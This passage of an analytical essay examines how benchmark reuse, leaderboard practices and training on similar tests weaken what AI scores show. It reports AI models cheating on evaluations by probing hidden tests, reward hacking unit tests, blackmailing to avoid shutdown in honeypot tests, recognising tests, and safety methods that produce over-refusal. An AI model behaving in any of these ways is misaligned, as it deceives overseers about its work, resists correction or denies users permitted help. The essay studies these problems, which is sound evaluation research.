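Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions for companies and researchers, allows a more direct comparison. Like Netflix, it uses one part of the test for a public leaderboard and keeps another part private for the final ranking. If contestants had overfitted the public part, their scores on the private part would be worse. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams that had tried to predict the quality of photographs. The public scores came from 3,600 test cases and the private ones from 8,400. The top 50 submissions did slightly better on the private part, a difference that chance could easily explain. Using the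 Ladder would have changed the final ranking very little.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a clearer case of overfitting, in a Kaggle contest about detecting the Higgs boson. Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth among nearly 2,000 participants. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Eighth place is still a good result in a contest of that size, so most of the team's success was real.

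*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of competitions, concludes that contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Its examples include the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. These show that serious overfitting happens, but because they are extreme cases, we can't infer from them how common it is.

Reuse may often have done so little harm partly because good models tend to make the same mistakes. Blum and Hardt found that the best submissions in the photograph competition mostly failed on the same cases, which would reduce the advantage of choosing among them, as it does with correlated checkpoints. The tests also had thousands of items, so luck added less to the highest score.

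*Datasets* suggests another reason, which it calls the leaderboard principle. Researchers usually publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous record, so the published scores resemble the output of the Ladder. Blum and Hardt make a similar point about individual developers, who in effect follow the Ladder if they use a test only to check whether their latest version scores well above their previous best. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on developers' habits. A developer who can see every score to two decimal places may start to act on small differences, and readers won't be able to tell from her publications that she did.

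Luck can affect scores much more on small tests. By 2024, ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same private set of 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers had kept the tasks secret but still acknowledged a risk of overfitting. With 100 tasks, the formula gives a margin of 14 points for one version and 25 points for 10,000 versions fixed in advance. The margin could in principle be larger if developers used earlier scores to decide what to submit next.

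### Private tests on a public leaderboard

When a developer publishes only her best score, readers can't correct for the number of versions she tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

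Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test unreleased models on the site under other names and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 such models from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 family, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models on the leaderboard.

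How much this practice raises a score is disputed. In its summary of a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points to the best score, but its main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of this effect depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

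LMArena's figure is plausible. If a model wins about half its contests, its score has a standard error of roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high with 3,000 votes each, and about 25 points too high with 1,000. A gain of 50 or 100 points would therefore have to come mostly from real differences between the versions.

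Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the site itself, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error, around 20 points each, overlapped. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from this kind of chance variation. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, publishing the better of two identical entries would add about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may have reflected a real difference between them.

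LMArena's better argument is that the bias fades as visitors cast new votes, because a model that was lucky in private testing won't stay lucky. The company promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. The new votes are use-novel, since the developer chose the model before anyone cast them. But if the earlier votes stay in the average, an initial bias of 11 points would still be about 5 or 6 points once there were as many new votes as old ones.

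The leaderboard side's *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that choosing a version that is really better isn't a problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. This is right about the chosen model, but less convincing if readers treat the ranking as a comparison of the companies' training methods. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with weaker models on average ranked higher because it could test several and publish the best, while its rival entered only one. LMArena says that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies seemed to know they could do this.

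Private testing also gives companies more of the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of requests with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model with and without Arena data. When this data made up 70% of the fine-tuning mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena itself.

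### The version that earned the score

The argument that a benchmark should help developers find their best model assumes that they then release that model. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but it had entered a different version in the Arena. In its launch announcement, Meta attributed its Arena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". In a later statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes along with the announcement, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

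LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the newsletter article *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules didn't expressly forbid customized versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. New votes would not have corrected this mistake. They would have measured the experimental version more and more accurately, while telling users little about the model they could download.

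Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's report on the interview, the team used different models for different benchmarks. This can mislead readers even if every score is accurate. Suppose one version scores 80% on a mathematics test and 60% on a coding test, while another scores 60% and 80%. A table of the best result for each test would show 80% on both, which neither version can achieve.

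## What does a score show when training rewarded the same metric?

A developer who picks the best of 20 checkpoints uses 20 scores and changes no weights, whereas a reinforcement learning run may use millions of scores, and every batch changes the weights.

The source of the reward depends on the task. For mathematics problems, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it can run the model's code against unit tests, which check whether the code gives the right output for certain inputs. A program can't check essays or advice this way, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then use its score for an answer as the reward.

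None of these measures is the same as good work. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a programming task pass the unit tests 40% of the time. In one attempt in 100, it instead writes code that makes the testing program report success. This trick always works, so the average pass rate is 40.6%. Because the trick scores well above that average, each training update makes the model more likely to use it. If nothing stops this, the pass rate will approach 100% while the model's programming stays the same. A rising pass rate is therefore weak evidence of better programming, because we would expect it whether or not the programming improved.

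Training can only reinforce a trick that the model tries. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty reward programs, notes that a model cannot exploit a checker's error if it is too weak to produce the kind of output the checker wrongly accepts. A checker that worked well for one model may therefore fail for a more capable one.

### One judge for training and another for scoring

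To see when a reward stops tracking the quality it is meant to measure, researchers need a measure of that quality that training does not reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built an artificial one because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human preferences. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

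The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization.

They found it both with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. For best-of-*n*, the gold score follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the optimized model's choices have moved from the original model's, and *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, the gold score starts at 0, reaches 0.83 when the proxy picks from 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and is down to 0.66 with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, then tested it with *n* up to 60,000.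 In the philosophers' sense, their formula accommodated the earlier results and predicted the later ones.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. As with the best of 20 checkpoints, choosing by a score with random errors favours luck as well as quality, so the proxy overstates the improvement. But if the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, more optimization still improves quality. For quality to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons that trained the proxy, it may keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help.

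In the experiments, larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons allowed more real improvement, though training a proxy on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was almost useless. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall with methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

The gold score is not strictly use-novel, since the gold model's verdicts trained the proxy. It can still reveal overoptimization because nobody trained the language model to raise it. If a developer stops training when such a second judge's score peaks, she is selecting by that score, which introduces selection bias. That bias is usually much smaller than the effect of rewarding the score directly.

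Outside the laboratory, there is no gold model. Fresh human ratings can replace it, but people sometimes approve of work that only looks good. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A second judge watching from the same angle would have made the same mistake. Their experiment excludes this problem because it defines quality as the gold model's score.

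### Random rewards and remembered problems

If a developer rewards a model for correct answers to a benchmark's own questions, a high score supports only the item claim, as with any other leak. Some methods train on the test questions without the answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one.

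Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that this method greatly improved Alibaba's Qwen models but often did nothing for other models. They also tried rewards that contained even less information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate collection of mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

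| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of that gain. At most about 8 points therefore depended on the reward being right, though someone who saw only the full gain would probably have credited the reward with teaching the model a great deal of mathematics. Llama and OLMo models improved very little or got worse with the random and wrong rewards.

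Shao and colleagues suggested that training had brought out a useful habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those solutions and in 28.0% of the rest. After training, even with uninformative rewards, it wrote code more than 90% of the time. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if its accuracy with code had stayed the same, always writing code would have raised its score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

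Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500 in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. A related Qwen model, given even less of the text, correctly supplied the rest of a problem about powers of 2²⁴ that began "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark.

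Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems at random, so that the model could not have seen them. They trained the model on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's results, rewarding answers at random had no reliable effect, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its results.

They concluded that memory explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment is good evidence that random rewards don't improve mathematical performance in general, but weaker evidence about why they helped on MATH-500. Long sums with fractions and cubes differ from competition problems in more ways than novelty, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The annual AIME competition offers a closer comparison. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems.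 On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards that did not use the correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. This fits the memory explanation, but each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points.

Both groups attribute the ability of random rewards to teach a model anything, even to recite, to a safety limit in the training algorithm. The limit discourages any token's probability from changing by more than about 20% in one round. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel out on average, except when a probability has moved past the limit, where the algorithm tends to push it back. For a token with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, so the corrections go both ways. For a token with a probability of 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%. No probability can exceed 100%, so only the upward correction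 occurs. Random rewards therefore reinforce whatever the model was already very likely to do, which could be reciting a memorized answer or writing code.

Part of the gain may only reflect a starting score that formatting had lowered. Wu and colleagues found that the original model did much worse with Alibaba's official chat formatting than without it, and that training largely brought the model back to its unformatted score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several reports of gains from reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues'. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with ordinary prompting.

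The dispute is still open. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third position, that random rewards help strong models in general, because some models outside the Qwen family also improved and the effect of the limit is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards on problems that, as far as its authors could tell, were not in the model's training data. It concludes that the limit mainly makes a model's choices less varied. Wu and colleagues' explanation concerns the test problems, so using clean problems for the reinforcement learning does not by itself rule it out.

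On any of these accounts, the model learned no mathematics from the random reward. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published in 2026 recommends training with random rewards as a control whenever researchers test a new method. Subtracting the control's gain from the new method's gain gives a better estimate of what the method contributed, but the model's score still includes any answers it remembered.

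### Giving every model the same practice

Developers can check that their training tasks don't repeat a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for shared text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can show that a model did not train on the test items, but not how much it practised tasks of the same form.

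Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this kind of practice affects comparisons between models. They tested 56 language models on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Models trained after November 2023 scored an average of 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8k than older models trained with the same amount of computation. Around that date, developers had begun adding questions and instructions to their pretraining text and choosing its contents by benchmark results.

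The researchers then tried the remedy that Hardt recommends in his essay, fine-tuning every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8k, 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the average difference between the two groups fell to half a point on both tests.

Two further experiments tested whether practice was the cause. In the first, the researchers gave the practice material to only one group of older models, which opened a gap between the groups of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8k. Fine-tuning both groups closed the gap. In the second, they took two benchmarks on which newer models had no advantage and listed the possible answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. The newer models then led by 11 or 12 points. The questions were the same in both formats,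 so memory of the questions can't easily explain this lead, which came from the newer models being better at multiple-choice tests.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think banning such practice would be futile, because nobody can reliably detect it and much of it is legitimate. They compare it to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude did better. The organizers of later Games did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Giving models equal practice removes one explanation for a difference in scores, that one model had practised the task and the other had not, but it does not make the test use-novel for any model.

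The adjustment works best for comparing models as starting points for further training. Before it, Qwen 1.5 appeared clearly better than Llama 2 and the older Pythia models, relative to the computation used to train them. Afterwards, the three families were about equal. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work would learn more from the adjusted scores.

Giving all the models equal practice shows little about how good any of them is. All 56 might have become better at multiple-choice tests without gaining any knowledge. Equal practice also can't remove the advantage of a model that has memorized answers the others haven't. It can hide real differences too, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model more than the test format. If one developer had already taught its model arithmetic, the adjusted comparison leaves out that advantage.

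### A grader that accepts the wrong things

A model can learn a grader's flaws without seeing any of the benchmark's questions if its training tasks used the same kind of grader. For example, if a model has learned to pass unit tests without solving the task, this will also help it on a benchmark graded by unit tests, and searching the training data for the benchmark's questions will not reveal the problem.

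An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of such behaviour can matter. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

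METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the task is considered too long for the model, exactly at its limit or well within its abilities.

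Each way of scoring the cheating has a defect. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure is better for a user who needs the work done properly, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removes evidence where it is most needed, and left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond others in software and research work, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

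METR does not say that its tasks were in OpenAI's training data, and it does not trace the cheating to any particular reward. It adds that the instructions given to a model can affect how often it cheats. The case therefore doesn't establish that training on a similar grader caused the cheating. It does show that new tasks alone would not have made the score reliable, because the uncertainty came from what the grader accepted. Every figure also depends on METR noticing the cheating, since an undetected trick counts as a success under all three rules.

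### When the metric is the goal

So far the reward has stood for something else, such as helpful advice or working software, but sometimes a developer wants exactly what the reward measures. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever the program accepts its proof of a certain theorem, and the program accepts one after a million attempts. Training selected the model for this success, so it is an accommodation. But the theorem is proved, and a mathematician can rely on it without knowing how many attempts the model made or what it trained on.

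As in Mayo's example of the class average, the reason is that a sound checker would not accept a false proof, however hard the model searched for one. An accepted proof has therefore passed a severe test, even though the developer rewarded the model for passing it. A set of unit tests rarely gives this assurance, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

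Even here, the reward can differ from the goal. The checker may have a bug that accepts a bad step, and a long search makes finding one more likely. Perhaps more often, the formal statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant. If someone accidentally omits a condition, the theorem may become trivial, and the model will earn its reward without proving the intended result. People have to check the statement themselves, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

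The accepted proof is also much weaker evidence about the model than about the theorem. A model that found the proof after a million rewarded attempts, or had seen it in a textbook, may be unable to prove the next theorem. A developer who claims a model is good at proving theorems still needs to test it on theorems it has not trained on and report how many attempts it needed.

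## What is a safety score worth after training on similar tests?

Developers also reward models for passing safety tests, and often they should. Suppose a test shows that a model working as an office assistant will threaten to reveal an employee's affair to avoid being shut down. It would be reckless to release the model without trying to correct this. But once the developer has trained it on scenarios like this one, passing the test is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in situations she hasn't thought of.

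The developer can easily avoid this problem with a mathematics test, because she has plenty of other questions to train on. But leaving a known dangerous failure in place to preserve a safety test would put people at risk.

OpenAI's *長時間稼働モデル時代の安全性とアラインメント* (2026), a post about models that work for long periods, describes how one such model, in limited internal use, misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and improve the model's behaviour, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. That limit also applies to the new tests, which are less independent of the model than the old ones because the same failures guided both the tests and the corrections.

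### How a discovered failure becomes training data

In red-teaming, people or other AI models deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the aim as stress-testing specific safeguards. When a tester succeeds, the developer has a record of a request and a bad response. She can write a better response, or have a model write one, and generate many variations on the request. She can fine-tune the model on these examples or use the variations in reinforcement learning, with a reward for safe responses. If she also uses the original request to test later versions, her training data and her test come from the same discovery.

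A developer may correct a weakness found in one model when it trains the next. In June 2026 Anthropic reported weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5, including some in child safety. It had largely dealt with them by changing the standing instructions in its own app, and said it was working to address them when training future models. If it does, later models' results on similar tests will partly reflect that training.

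Developers are also automating these corrections. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes safety failures out of language models with little human help. The agent reduced failures such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). As corrections take less human effort, developers will probably make more of them, leaving fewer known failures outside the training data.

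### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that her model is broadly safe and that it is safe only where she has patched it. A broadly safe model would pass a new test 95% of the time, and a patched one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is broadly safe rises from 50% to

0.95/(0.95 + 0.20) = 83%.

Now suppose she has trained the model on tests of this kind, and that a patched model would therefore pass 90% of the time. A pass now gives

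0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

These figures are invented, but they show how a test can lose nearly all its value as evidence of broad safety while the pass rate goes up. In Mayo's terms, the claim of broad safety now passes with a severity of 0.10, down from 0.80.

Running more tests of the same kind strengthens the evidence only slowly. If the results are independent, it takes 29 passes on tests like those in the training data to support broad safety as strongly as one pass on the new kind. But the results are unlikely to be independent, because a patch that works on one variation of a scenario will probably work on most of the others.

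The training also makes a failure weaker evidence against broad safety. Before the training, a failure would have lowered the probability of broad safety from 50% to 6%. Afterwards, a failure lowers it only to 33%, since even a patched model now rarely fails. A wrong answer to a leaked question is still as informative as it was before the leak, because memory helps capable and weak models equally, whereas this training helps only the patched model.

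However, the developer can now learn a lot about the patch from a failure. Suppose she is 80% confident that it worked. The model has a 10% chance of failing the test if the patch worked and an 80% chance if it did not. A failure raises the probability that the patch did not work from 20% to 67%, while a pass lowers it to about 5%. She should keep running the old test because it is still a good test of whether she has corrected the failure she knew about.

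The calculation has so far left out the possibility that the training also made the model broadly safe. Suppose it does this for 30% of the models that would otherwise be safe only where patched. The probability of broad safety is then 65% before the developer runs any test, and a pass on a test like the training data raises it to just 66%. The developer has good reason to be more confident than she was at the start, but nearly all of the increase comes from her belief about the training method. To find out whether the 30% is realistic, she needs to know how far safety training carries over to situations it didn't cover.

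### Training on dilemmas like the test's

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this question in *Teaching Claude Why* using three tests. Each test gives the model a goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Such tests are called honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

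The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then had the AI explain the values behind its choice more fully, and training on these transcripts worked much better. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice but has no tempting action to take itself.

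| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, safe action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, safe action with fuller reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on these three tests, but they differed in an automated audit of behaviour across a wider range of situations. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audit measures, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of the audit. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on test-like scenarios risky, because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

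The quality of the explanations seems to matter at least as much as the kind of scenario. A model rewrote each response in the advice data to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%, worse than with the first set of similar dilemmas. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training data are better just because they are unlike the test.

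The advice model's score on the three tests isn't entirely use-novel either. The researchers compared many versions of their data on these tests, and the scores helped them decide which to use. A fall from 22% to 1% is far too large to come from lucky selection, but the researchers may have chosen data that suit these three tests particularly well. The audit is a better check on whether they did.

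Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which had not trained on the honeypots. These models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

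One possible explanation, from other Anthropic researchers' account of a method called model spec midtraining, is that examples of good behaviour don't determine which principle a model should learn from them. A model that declines to blackmail anyone in 10,000 transcripts may have learned to respect human oversight or only to avoid blackmail, and the transcripts are consistent with both. The researchers propose teaching the model the intended principles before showing it examples.

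The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those* reports that, in this method, documents explaining the values behind the rules worked better than lists of rules. Models given only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harmful behaviour. For example, a model might treat its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was supposed to prevent.

### One benchmark or several

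*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measures how far improvements on one safety benchmark carry over to others. In the study, AI agents try to reduce a particular failure in a small language model. Each agent proposes a training method, trains the model for about half an hour, receives the model's benchmark scores and tries again. The agent has the benchmarks' names but not their questions, and a monitor rejects any method that uses benchmark data.

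Chen and colleagues express improvement as the share of the remaining gap that a method closes:

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap, and one that gets worse has a negative result.

One experiment dealt with a failure called prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction that someone has hidden in a document or web page it is processing. The agents saw scores from only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. Chen and colleagues then tested the best method on three other benchmarks.

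| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection, which the agents saw | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The improvement dropped by about 83 and 69 percentage points on the two Tensor Trust benchmarks, but hardly at all on InjecAgent. The researchers reasonably conclude from these uneven results that optimizing one benchmark doesn't reliably produce a general improvement. InjecAgent was their usual held-out benchmark for this failure, and if they had tested the method only on that one, they would have concluded that it generalized very well.

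A second experiment was about jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. Three teams of agents each optimized for a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on the first benchmark, 24% on the second and 79% on the third. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had not been optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale.

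The rules kept test questions out of the training data, so searching the data for them would not explain these drops. The agents learned about the benchmark from its scores, as developers do when they choose checkpoints. Luck in picking the highest score was not the main reason for the drops. The models apparently got better at the kind of case in the benchmark they optimized, but not at resisting the same failure elsewhere.

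Some of the methods raised the safety score by making the model refuse too much. On the HarmBench jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Such a model might well be safe in new situations too, but only because it refuses most requests.

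Results were better in the main experiments, where agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Their best methods also improved the score on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures the researchers studied. Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model puts another through difficult situations over several turns. They used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit but made no choices based on the audit results, so Petri was the cleaner test. The chosen methods made the models safer in almost every comparison.

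Near the top of the rankings, however, the audits improved much less than the benchmark scores. Petri rates conversations from 1 to 10, with lower scores for safer behaviour. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A method near the bottom of the deception ranking slightly improved the benchmark results but worsened the audit score to 8.1. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the benefit stops growing near the middle or keeps growing slowly. The pattern resembles the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found with reward models, though the audit results don't clearly get worse at the top.

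Petri is no longer an independent test if agents optimize its score. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and compared them by their Petri results. The best method closed 65% of the gap, close to the released model's 72%. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it is weaker evidence of safety than the audits in the main experiment, because Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose the method.

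### What system cards report

Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card that accompanies a new model. To judge a score, readers need to know whether the safety training included scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that ever trained on synthetic versions of the honeypots. Opus 4.5 didn't misbehave on the same tests despite not having trained on those versions, so its result is better evidence of broad safety than Sonnet 4.5's, even though both models had blackmail rates at or near zero.

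A detailed set of results is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was trained on similar tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in longer conversations the model handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. If the training covered all three subjects with similar conversations, the improvement is weak evidence of broader safety, and the two declines suggest that part of the training didn't work. If it covered none of them, the improvement is stronger evidence of broader safety, and the declines aren't evidence that targeted training failed.

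OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on training the model's values, followed by tests of whether the model respects restrictions and avoids deceiving users. It also includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Outside evaluators are more likely to test something the developer didn't train for. But if they run the same scenarios on each new model and share the results, the developer can learn from those tests too.

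Some readers of system cards dispute developers' conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurance goes further than its evidence in places, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe. One reason it gives is that models may recognize when they are being tested, which would be a problem even if they had never been trained on similar tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use, though it had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

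*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's card, says of general claims of better alignment, "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." This is good advice whenever the training and the tests may overlap. Better results on known failures are worth reporting, but they don't by themselves show that a model will behave well elsewhere.

Problems found outside the tests designed to find them can also change a developer's assessment. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low". Its September card for Opus 5.5 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The models had behaved badly during tests of their hacking skills, so good results on alignment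 tests were no longer enough to support the earlier confidence.

### Real safety or a patch

Training on discovered failures could still produce broad safety if the failures are varied enough. Wilson's argument about simple solutions gives one reason to expect this. Correcting a single failure may teach a model only to avoid that failure. But if a developer corrects a thousand very different ones, it may be simpler for the model to learn a general respect for people's interests than a thousand separate exceptions. However, refusing every unusual request is also simple, as is behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test.

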